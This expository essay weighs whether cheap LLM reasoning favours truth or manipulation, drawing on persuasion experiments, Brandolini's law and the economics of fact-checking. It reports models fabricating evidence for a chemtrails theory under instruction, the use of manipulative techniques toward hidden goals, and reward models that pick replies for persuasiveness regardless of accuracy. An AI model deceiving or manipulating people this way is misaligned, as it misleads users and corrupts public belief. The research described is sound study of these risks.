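# Does cheap AI reasoning favor truth or manipulation in public debate?

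## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write and converse, can produce a false rumor in seconds and correct it just as quickly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. An American participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the white trails behind aircraft, to control people's behavior, and rated their confidence in the theory at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for the theory. It fabricated evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, the same model rebutted the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

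Both conversations used cheap machine cognition, which means having a machine draft an argument, look up a figure, check a claim or answer an objection at almost no cost. This work used to take a person time. A chatbot, an LLM offered for conversation, costs a dishonest user no more than an honest one. The question is which of these users gains more from cheap machine cognition.

Either answer is defensible. Costello and colleagues point out that people are less gullible than many assume and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so once arguments take almost no effort to make, their quality might decide the debate. But an argument may only need to look well supported to persuade people. In that case, a persuader who is free to invent evidence can build a more compelling case than an honest opponent who is limited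 to the facts.

### Truth-tracking, manipulation and error

Truth-tracking is the tendency of a person's or a public's beliefs to move toward what is true. Under the strict definition the philosopher Robert Nozick gave in 1981, tracking the truth of a claim means that a person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A correct belief can fail this test. For example, a voter might think a vaccine is safe only because their party's leader said so. Even if the voter is right, a different leader would have led them to the opposite belief about the same vaccine.

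Manipulation is changing people's beliefs in ways that work whether or not those beliefs are true. Lying is the clearest example. Presenting facts selectively and faking agreement also count, because they can persuade people of a false conclusion as well as a true one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but do not all agree on which tactics count. For example, making someone feel guilty about something they want to do looks manipulative, but perhaps it is not if the act is seriously immoral.

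Researchers who test AI systems need a way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion in a transcript. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, 2026) bases the distinction on the listener's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment. It says that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, and that in its most dangerous forms the target does not fully realize how or why their judgment is shifting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also identifies manipulation by the target's lack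 of full awareness, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence in practice.

All of these definitions concern the method of persuasion and don't depend on whether the conclusion is true. A speaker can manipulate someone into a true belief, for instance by inventing a statistic in favor of a vaccine that works. A speaker can also honestly persuade someone of something false if the best available evidence is misleading. Checking each statement in an argument is not enough to rule out manipulation, because a speaker can mislead with statements that are each true, which is called paltering. Costello and colleagues describe how an LLM can palter by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion.

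Honest error differs from manipulation in intent. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and define it as deliberately causing false beliefs, so someone who repeats a wrong figure in good faith is not deceiving anyone. With an LLM, the obvious place to look for intent is the operator's instructions. A voter who gets the wrong polling date from a chatbot sees the same message whatever the cause, but it is an error if the chatbot's information is out of date and a lie if the operator ordered the wrong date.

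But instructions do not explain everything a model does, so Akbulut and colleagues ran their model under two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. In the other, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, and counted how often it used manipulative techniques anyway.

Another kind of operator wants the most persuasive text and does not care whether it is accurate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. He distinguished it from lying, because a liar cares what the truth is and is trying to hide it.

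### Brandolini's law and asymmetric weapons

The best-known statement of the problem uses Frankfurt's word. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted what he called the bullshit asymmetry principle on Twitter. "The amount of energy needed to refute bullshit", he wrote, "is an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it." An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Brandolini had just read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and had then watched a television talk show in which the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi faced the journalist Marco Travaglio. The principle spread widely after someone photographed it on one of his conference slides in 2014, and it is now called Brandolini's law.

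The complaint is much older than Brandolini's law. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that falsehood flies and truth comes limping after it, which is a point about speed. The economist Frédéric Bastiat came closer to Brandolini in 1845, when he complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while showing it to be incomplete took long, dry dissertations. Brandolini's law is an adage, and its factor of ten is a figure of speech. Refuting a claim may no longer take more effort than making it once an LLM can do the refuting, but that is a separate question. The law also compares only effort, and a rumor that took a minute to write and ten minutes to refute has done little damage if nobody believed it.

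The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander looked at effectiveness instead, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). A symmetric weapon serves any side equally, while an asymmetric weapon works better for whoever is right. Violence is symmetric because a punch lands just as hard whoever throws it. The journalist Tim Harford had suggested that engaging stories and documentaries might succeed against misinformation where bare facts had failed. Alexander replied that a health institute can film the story of a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film the story of a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both hire good filmmakers, both films will be convincing. A side that relies on symmetric weapons can only "win by coincidence", when it has the better talent.

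His example of an asymmetric weapon was logical debate, but he claimed the advantage only for ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. He acknowledged that such conditions may never occur. Debate is also slow because it works on one person at a time, and it works only on people who are willing to talk in good faith.

LLMs let a single operator hold any number of one-to-one conversations at once, so a shortage of debaters no longer keeps debate from scaling. They don't guarantee good faith, because an operator with a hidden goal can supply the patience and citations of a good debater without any interest in finding out who is right. An asymmetry can also work against truth. Alexander took up that worry two years later in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), an essay released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. Brandolini's law, if it is correct, describes an asymmetry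 of this kind.

### Three meanings of "favors"

To say that cheap AI reasoning "favors" truth can mean at least three things. It can mean that the same persuader changes people's beliefs more in a conversation when arguing for a true position than for a false one. This difference is called the truth advantage. It can also mean that changing a belief costs less for the side that is right, or that the beliefs of a whole population become more accurate.

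These can differ, as an invented example shows. A city of 100,000 people has safe tap water. A health agency and a rumor campaign use the same LLM to talk to residents, and each has $30,000 to spend. The agency pays staff to check its claims before using them, while the rumor campaign doesn't check its claims.

| | Health agency (true claim) | Rumor campaign (false claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement per conversation | 12 points | 8 points |
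| Cost per conversation | $3 | $1 |
| Cost per point of belief | 25 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Conversations for $30,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Total movement | 120,000 points | 240,000 points |

The LLM favors truth by 4 points per conversation, but it favors the rumor on cost, because each point of belief costs the rumor's side half as much. If no resident talks to both sides, the average belief in the city ends up 1.2 points further from the truth. If the agency had $90,000, with the effects per conversation and the prices unchanged, it would reach 30,000 people and the average would move 1.2 points toward the truth instead.

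The cost comparison is fragile too. The agency's extra $2 is a verification cost, the money needed to check whether a claim is true. Both sides also face an exposure cost, the time or money needed to get someone to pay attention to a message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than generating it. Suppose exposure costs both sides another $20 per resident. The agency then pays about $1.92 per point, less than the rumor campaign's $2.63. With these numbers, the agency becomes the cheaper side once exposure costs more than $3 a person. A small truth advantage can thus matter a great deal when exposure is expensive, but it hardly matters when exposure is nearly free.

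The answer can depend on what the researchers measure, even within a single experiment. Costello and colleagues use "debunking" for arguing against a conspiracy theory and "bunking" for arguing in favor of it. With three of the four models in their last study, bunking changed private beliefs about as much as debunking did, but debunking had a much larger effect on what participants said they would post online.

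### How experiments measure belief

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of AI persuasion generally measure how much people agree with a statement before and after they read a text or have a conversation. They usually use a scale from 0 to 100. Beliefs also change for other reasons, and people who choose to talk to a chatbot may differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore use random assignment, in which chance decides who gets which conversation. The groups are then alike on average in education, politics and stubbornness, so researchers can reasonably attribute a later difference between them to the conversation.

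Costello and colleagues had each participant name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned them to bunking or debunking. The uncertainty matters because if the researchers had debunked theories to believers and promoted them to skeptics, they would have been comparing different kinds of people as well as different kinds of argument.

The size of a study's effect depends partly on what it compares its conversations with, so a 10-point effect in one of the following studies is not quite the same as a 10-point effect in another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, subtracted the average opinion of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read information cards that leaned toward one side, so the measured effect is what a conversation adds to reading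 slanted material. Costello and colleagues used no such group and reported the change from before to after, because earlier work with the same design had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

Points and percentages are also easy to confuse. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points from an average of 55, or 22 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that LLMs told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, against 8.34 points for LLMs simply told to be persuasive. The fact-based instruction was 27 percent more persuasive, but the difference was only 2.26 points.

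Each estimate has a margin of uncertainty, usually given as a 95 percent confidence interval. For the 12.1-point fall, the interval runs from 10.1 to 14.1. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true average effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. In the same experiment, bunking moved people about 1.5 points further than debunking, but the interval for the gap ran from roughly 1 point in debunking's favor to 4 points in bunking's. The experiment therefore did not detect a difference, but this does not show that the two effects are equal.

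Individual people vary a lot around the average. The participant who came to believe in chemtrails moved 50 points, while the average for bunking in that experiment was 11.9. The ratings are also self-reports, given minutes after the conversation ends. Akbulut and colleagues went further and asked people to act on their final view, first by committing in principle and then by committing money.

Lowering someone's rating of a conspiracy theory brings them closer to the truth only if the theory is false. Costello and colleagues checked this with a web-connected LLM, which rated 91 percent of their participants' theories as false and 2 percent as true, with the rest in between. A persuasion effect is not by itself evidence of harm, since people can shift by the same number of points when they give up a false belief as when they acquire one. Akbulut and colleagues called their measure of belief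 change "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative" because honest arguments may have produced part of the change.

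## The costs of making, checking and refuting claims

In a persuasion experiment, the researchers supply the argument and the participant has agreed to pay attention. Outside the laboratory, someone has to produce the argument and get people's attention, and anyone who wants to correct a false claim has to do the same for the correction. A public dispute requires at least four kinds of effort or expense, and AI reduces some of them much more than others.

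### Four costs

Suppose a false post says that a city's polling places close at 6 p.m., when they close at 8. An LLM cuts the cost of writing the post (the production cost) to a fraction of a cent. Getting a voter to notice it also has a cost (the exposure cost). AI can help choose the audience and the wording, but voters have limited time to read each day, and every other post competes for it.

Some claims take more work to check than others. An LLM with web search can look up official closing times in seconds. Checking a post about what an official said in a private meeting may require calling someone who was there, and AI does not make that person more willing to talk.

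Delivering a correction takes extra work because it has to reach the particular people who heard the rumor. A commenter on *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, pictured a rumor and its correction as two random walks through a social network, where the correction needs far more messages to reach half of the people who heard the rumor. Suppose 5,000 people in a city of 100,000 saw the false closing time. If the city shows its correction to residents at random, it has to reach 50,000 people, ten times the rumor's audience, to reach half of those who saw the rumor.

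A social media platform can avoid most of this waste, because it has a record of who shared the post. Outside the United States, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, attaches a notice to posts that fact-checkers have rated false and notifies people who have already shared them (*How fact-checking works*, 2025). X relies on Community Notes, which are short, sourced corrections shown under a post. An LLM can draft a note in seconds, but X shows it only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

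Corrections attached to posts change behavior. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* covers research by economists and the news agency AFP. AFP's fact-checks led people to engage less with false posts. But Meta also shows such posts to fewer people, so the drop in engagement doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds.

### A worked budget

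This example uses invented numbers to show how these costs interact. One side has $3,000 to make false claims, and the other has $3,000 to check them.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a false claim | $10 | $0.01 |
| Cost of checking a claim | $300 | $0.50 |
| Claims made for $3,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Claims checked for $3,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Share of claims checked | 3.3% | 2% |

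When the budgets for making and checking claims are equal, the share of claims checked is the cost of making a claim divided by the cost of checking one. That share was 1 in 30 before AI and is 1 in 50 with it, because checking has become 600 times cheaper while making claims has become 1,000 times cheaper.

However, a checker can cover more of what people see even as the cost ratio gets worse, because no audience reads 300,000 claims. Before AI, people could notice all 300 claims, and the checker covered only 3.3 percent of them. With AI, if people can notice only 1,000 of the 300,000 claims, the checker can check all 1,000 for $500, a sixth of its budget.

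This works only if the checker learns in time which 1,000 claims people are noticing. If it picks its 6,000 claims at random, it will cover about 20 of the 1,000. Another commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that most nonsense never convinces anyone, so only the claims that do convince people need refuting. But it may be hard to identify those claims before they spread.

Human fact-checkers have often been too slow. According to Tech Policy Press' *Meta dropped fact checking because of politics*, the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact checked 54 pieces of Facebook content in January 2020, finishing 9 within 24 hours of the post and 23 within a week. If a post gets 80 percent of its views on the first day, a notice attached on the second day comes too late for those views. Faster checking would help even if it were no cheaper.

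The $500 also covers only the checking. Readers still have to notice the 1,000 corrections among everything else competing for their attention, and the cost of reaching each reader may not have fallen.

### The information pollution model

The worked budget takes the number of false claims as given. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) modeled why people produce false claims and why so few readers check them. They use "pollution" to mean low-quality content, which is easy to produce and may be false or misleading, whereas high-quality content is accurate and takes expertise to make.

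The model is a game in three stages. A platform moves first and decides how strictly to moderate and how widely to show each kind of content. Producers see these choices and decide what to make. Consumers then see each item with an imperfect indication of its quality, and decide whether to make the effort to find out for certain.

The platform takes a share of the advertising revenue from everything people see. Removing a misleading post costs it twice, since it pays for the moderation and loses the advertising. A producer's profit on each item is

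(1 − θ) × ρ × γ − c

where ρ is the advertising revenue, θ is the platform's share, γ is how much the platform amplifies the item, and c is what the item cost to make. In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, an item earns 4 units of revenue and the platform keeps a quarter. With γ at 1, the producer makes a profit on anything that costs less than 3 units to make. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. It matters to the producer only if it changes the cost or the amplification.

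Zhang and Zhang assume that AI can replace skilled workers in making low-quality content, but that high-quality content needs both. Under these assumptions, a fall in the price of AI helps low-quality producers more. With the simulation's starting values, their cost formula implies that halving the price of AI makes low-quality content about 46 percent cheaper to produce and high-quality content about 16 percent cheaper.

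Consumers check an item when their verification cost, k, is lower than the expected value of knowing the answer:

k < p × ΔU(high) + (1 − p) × ΔU(low)

Here p is the consumer's estimate of the chance that the item is high-quality, and each ΔU is what the consumer would gain from knowing the item's quality for certain, given that it is high or low. For example, a reader might think an article recommending a supplement is 80 percent likely to be reliable. Certainty would be worth 25 cents if the article is reliable and $4 if it isn't, because the reader would avoid a useless purchase. A check is therefore worth 0.8 × $0.25 + 0.2 × $4, or $1, and the reader will check if it costs less than that.

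The rule leaves out the benefit to other readers. If 50 others would each gain 10 cents from the result of a $3 check, they would gain $5 in total, but no single reader has a reason to pay for it. In the model, all consumers use signals of quality that become more accurate as more people check. Consumers aren't paid for the benefit their checking gives others, so they check too little. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good.

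Zhang and Zhang propose a separate remedy for each failure in the market. A tax on low-quality content would make producers pay for the harm they cause. Requiring content to carry a record of its origin would make the signals of quality more accurate. A legal duty to consider users' welfare would change the platform's goals. They prove that combining the three can produce the best possible outcome if technology does not change and the government has all the information it needs.

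That condition is hard to meet, because a tax on low-quality content requires someone to decide which content is low-quality. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that such measures could lead to censorship. Their simulation also supports the combined policy less clearly than their proof does. The combined policy raised welfare the most, by 2.3 percent, but it lowered pollution only from 0.774 to 0.753, on a scale where 1 means that low-quality content gets all the attention. Making content easier to check, on its own, lowered pollution to 0.612.

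### What AI does to the price of a check

Zhang and Zhang's most pessimistic result is that progress in AI makes the public worse off. When they lowered the price of AI from 1.4 to 0.6 in the simulation, pollution rose from 0.568 to 0.954. But in this model, AI helps people write misleading articles and never helps anyone check them, because consumers' verification costs do not depend on the price of AI.

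*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out cheaper checking. It models a game between a regulator, an AI company, and users who adopt or ignore the company's information. The company pays extra to produce accurate information, while false information costs it nothing to produce. Accuracy pays only if sales, regulatory rewards, and avoided penalties and reputational losses together exceed this extra cost. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can make accuracy pay. Users in the game cannot check information before adopting it, so cheaper checking cannot directly help.

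Fact-checking with AI has become cheap. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that its system, built from small language models, costs about $1 per 100 claims to run, compared with about $3 for GPT-4o with web search. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of writing and checking misinformation. Seven LLMs wrote false or misleading articles, and an AI agent then checked them with web searches. An article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, which is 12.4 times as much and happens to be close to Brandolini's factor of ten.

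The ratio varied from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article. Most of this variation came from the price of writing, since a check cost about 15 to 22 cents whichever model had written the text. Even at a ratio of 169, the check cost only 21.6 cents. At the average price, checking all 1,000 claims that people notice in the worked budget would cost about $179, if each claim took as much work to check as one of these articles.

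Huang and colleagues' agent could search only public information, so these prices do not include interviews or expert advice. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human verification to become more expensive even as automation gets cheaper, because experts are scarce and it can take a long time to find out whether work was right. They are writing about AI agents that do long and complex jobs, but the same reasons apply to a claim about the long-term effects of a new drug. Zhang and Zhang's assumption of a fixed verification cost may be reasonable or even optimistic for this kind of claim, but it does not fit claims that anyone can settle from public records.

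Reading the result of an AI check also takes time. If a reader's time is worth $20 an hour, one minute of reading costs 33 cents, more than the AI check itself. That cost would remain even if AI were free. Zhang and Zhang's simulations show that cheaper AI production increases pollution and that cheaper checking reduces it. Their test of AI prices held checking costs fixed, so it cannot show which effect would be larger if both costs fell together.

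### The loss of costly signals

Readers have always judged most claims without checking them, partly by looking for signs of effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it stands for.

Suppose a researcher who knows a subject well can write a fluent, well-sourced article about it in two hours, while someone who is bluffing needs ten hours to write one that looks as good. If each is willing to spend up to five hours to get readers' attention, only the researcher will write one, and readers can reasonably treat good sourcing as a sign of knowledge. With an LLM, both can write the article in ten minutes, so both will, and readers can no longer tell from its appearance whether the author knows the subject.

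Scientific writing offers evidence of this change. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and used a detection program to estimate which were written with an LLM's help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers not flagged as LLM-assisted, but with a lower chance among those that were flagged. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

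The study does not show that using an LLM makes research worse. The detection program probably misses authors who heavily edit the LLM's text, so careless users could be overrepresented in the LLM group. Even before LLMs, judging research by its prose was partly unfair, because it rewarded fluent English as well as careful work. Authors who began using LLMs posted more papers, and the increase was largest among scholars with Asian names. An accurate claim by someone who writes awkward English may now be taken more seriously.

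Job applications show how readers respond when AI makes tailored writing easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals on Freelancer.com, where programmers and other workers bid for short jobs. They found that tailoring a proposal to the job worked as a signal of ability, in Spence's sense, until LLMs disrupted it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used the tool. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and the worker's chance of hearing from the employer fell by 52 percent.

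The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool. These workers lost much of the benefit of their effort because employers could not tell their letters from the automatic ones. An honest writer in a public debate could lose out in the same way.

Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22 percent. If the public likewise relies more on known sources, that will favor truth where those sources are accurate, but newcomers with correct but unfamiliar claims will find it harder to get attention. Voters may also adjust more slowly than employers, who have money at stake and can see how their hires turn out. Cui and colleagues found that the change was larger among employers who had hired recently. While readers still treat polished prose as a sign of effort, bluffers gain the most from AI.

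### One decisive error

Some critics think Brandolini had the asymmetry backwards. Elliot Temple's *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* (2026) argues that criticism is easier than proof. One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, which a million black ravens cannot prove. An airplane with many good features can still crash because of a single mistake in its engine. A critic can therefore refute a claim by finding one decisive error, without answering every point in its favor, no matter how easy the claim was to produce.

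*Brandolini's Law*, an entry in a glossary of Temple's philosophy, applies this to nonsense in general. An unsupported claim gives no reason to believe it, so asking for a source is a complete reply and takes less effort than making the claim did. The entry makes an exception for fabricated sources, which can take real research to expose.

Cheap AI makes that exception much more important. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, the software engineer Phil Calçado describes the problem in his workplace. When colleagues offered casual opinions on a plan they had not studied, he used to ask for their references and a worked-out alternative, and most of them dropped the subject. Now they can ask an LLM to make their case, and it produces a long, plausible document full of errors. If Calçado lists the errors, they can paste his list back into the LLM and ask for a reply. Each round takes him hours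 and them almost no effort. He has decided to stop engaging with such documents, which saves him time, but doing the same in a public debate would leave the claim unanswered.

Calçado could also use an LLM to find the errors, which would make the contest more even. But finding an error does not always settle the dispute. A reader of Temple's essay objected that a criticism can itself be wrong, just as a single observation can be, so people still have to weigh one piece of evidence against another. Temple replied that "decisive" means only that the criticism and the claim cannot both be true, and that any conclusion remains open to revision. That reply defends the logic, but the audience still has to judge whether to accept the criticism.

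A discussion on Gelman's blog illustrates the difference between finding errors and getting people to act on them. A commenter called Kaiser said Brandolini's law was false, because mathematicians can dismiss a bad proof very quickly. He also cited the food researcher Brian Wansink, who spent far longer producing his flawed studies than critics needed to find the errors. Gelman agreed. But someone replied in the same thread that spotting the errors had been the easy part, and that most of the effort went into convincing powerful people to act.

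So criticizing a claim can be easy while persuading people remains hard. Gelman also noted that showing the evidence for a claim to be weak is much easier than proving the claim false. That may satisfy a statistician but not someone who already believes the claim. Even a patient rebuttal usually changes people's minds only partly, as in Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations.

### One correction for many copies

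Fact-checkers have a large advantage of scale because they can reuse corrections. If a check costs $300 and a platform attaches the result to 10,000 copies of a post, the check costs 3 cents per copy. Meta's software does this automatically for content that is identical or nearly identical to something fact-checkers have rated.

Someone spreading a false claim can easily use an LLM to reword it thousands of times, so that no two posts are nearly identical. Meta generally does not add notices to reworded versions, on the grounds that a small change in wording can make a false claim true. For example, "the city's water contains lead above the legal limit" may be false while "the city's water contains lead" is true. A system that treated these as the same claim would label an accurate post as false.

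The alternative is to match claims by meaning. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) is part of research on using LLMs to recognize when a new post repeats a claim that someone has already checked. At Huang and colleagues' average prices, a new version of a false article costs 1.45 cents to produce, while a fresh check costs 17.86 cents. If an LLM could match the new version to an old correction for 1 cent, the response would cost less than the article.

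Whether claim matching works depends on how often it makes mistakes. A system that requires a close match will miss many reworded claims, while one that accepts loose matches will label true posts as false and give people a reason to distrust its other labels. Rewording also sets the campaign back, because a new post starts without the likes and shares that the original collected, and the campaign has to win its audience again.

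## How AI conversations change political opinions

A voter who agrees to discuss a political issue with a chatbot may not change their mind. If accurate arguments persuade voters more than inaccurate ones, these conversations favor whoever is right, which makes them what Scott Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon. But voters may respond mainly to something any operator can get from an LLM, such as a long list of statistics. In that case, both sides can use the conversations equally well.

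Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 to study what makes these conversations persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, tested 19 LLMs and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a topic such as immigration or housing before and after discussing it with an LLM or reading a message from one. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns, where a turn is one message from each side.

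Few of these positions are simply true or false, so someone who comes to support higher public sector pay, for example, has not moved toward or away from the truth. But the researchers also checked the 466,769 factual claims the LLMs made, so they could see whether accurate claims persuaded people better than inaccurate ones.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading its arguments. Participants who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points toward its position, and those who discussed the issue with the same model moved 3.6 points further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but its studies were smaller and so less able to detect a difference of this size.

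Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several changes that an operator or developer could make. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and each change added something to the effect:

| Change | Added movement |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 points |
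| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That gain is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from training a model with 100 times more computing power.

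The two versions differed in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. In one method, they trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were.

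The other method, reward modeling, worked better. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would change opinions most. Its training data was 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the participant's opinion had changed. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies per turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The score measured only expected persuasion, so an accurate reply had no advantage over an inaccurate one unless it was also more persuasive.

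Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Using a reward model to choose among draft replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a propagandist could use one without a large AI company's cooperation. Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because these models' draft replies resemble one another, so choosing among them would make little difference.

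Personalization, which fears about AI propaganda often focus on, had the smallest effect. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and training models on details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added more than a point. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length. Both did worse than simply instructing the model to be persuasive. LLMs may just be bad at these techniques, perhaps because people doubt that an AI's sympathy is real.

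### Information density

Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models given the basic instruction, and they also made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density, and argue it explains much of AI's persuasiveness.

Among the eight instructions tested, those that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few instructions were compared, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, against fewer than 10 under other instructions, and was also most persuasive when told to use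 facts. Reward modeling added about one claim per conversation in the open models and clearly made them more persuasive. In the commercial models, it added fewer claims and less persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models.

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An LLM told to use evidence may also write longer replies or organize its argument better, and these changes could explain some of the effect.

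*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models on about 19,000 Americans and found no overall gain in persuasion from instructing the models to rely on information. With GPT-5, the share of people who agreed with the chatbot rose by 11.0 percentage points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose by 20.3 points with the instruction and 17.4 without it, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

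Chen and colleagues also had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for how prominently they featured ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change, while urging people to take action had the strongest relationship. The earlier result was based on a count of claims rather than a rating of how prominent the evidence was, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. A chatbot may also be more likely to suggest an action, such as calling a politician, when the participant is already starting to agree. Still, these ratings mean that telling an LLM to be factual is not a reliable way to make it persuasive.

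### AI against expert persuaders

If AI's strength comes from information density, it should have an advantage over people, who cannot type facts nearly as fast. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg and Ibrahim, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used written messages rather than conversations. The experiment, with 4,955 participants, compared messages by professional political consultants with messages by GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the consultants overall and more persuasive on some issues.

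*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in live text conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

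| Persuader | Preparation | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing with the AI | 9.7 points |
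| AI | Instruction to provide information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made about 54 percent more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each person's persuasive effect separately, no one's exceeded the AI's average.

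The researchers then limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less. Their enjoyment fell too, but only about half as much.

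This is better evidence for information density than the earlier correlations, because the researchers deliberately changed the AI's output. But they changed its length and speed along with its number of claims, and long, fast messages may also persuade by leaving readers less time to think of objections. When the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, claims were more closely associated with persuasion, so length alone is a less likely explanation.

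Unlike real campaigners, the debaters also couldn't paste in prepared answers, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A campaign volunteer with a good file of replies might close part of the gap. But for someone typing every reply from scratch, having the better case may not be enough against an AI that makes about eight times as many claims as even the coached debaters did.

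### Persuasion and accuracy

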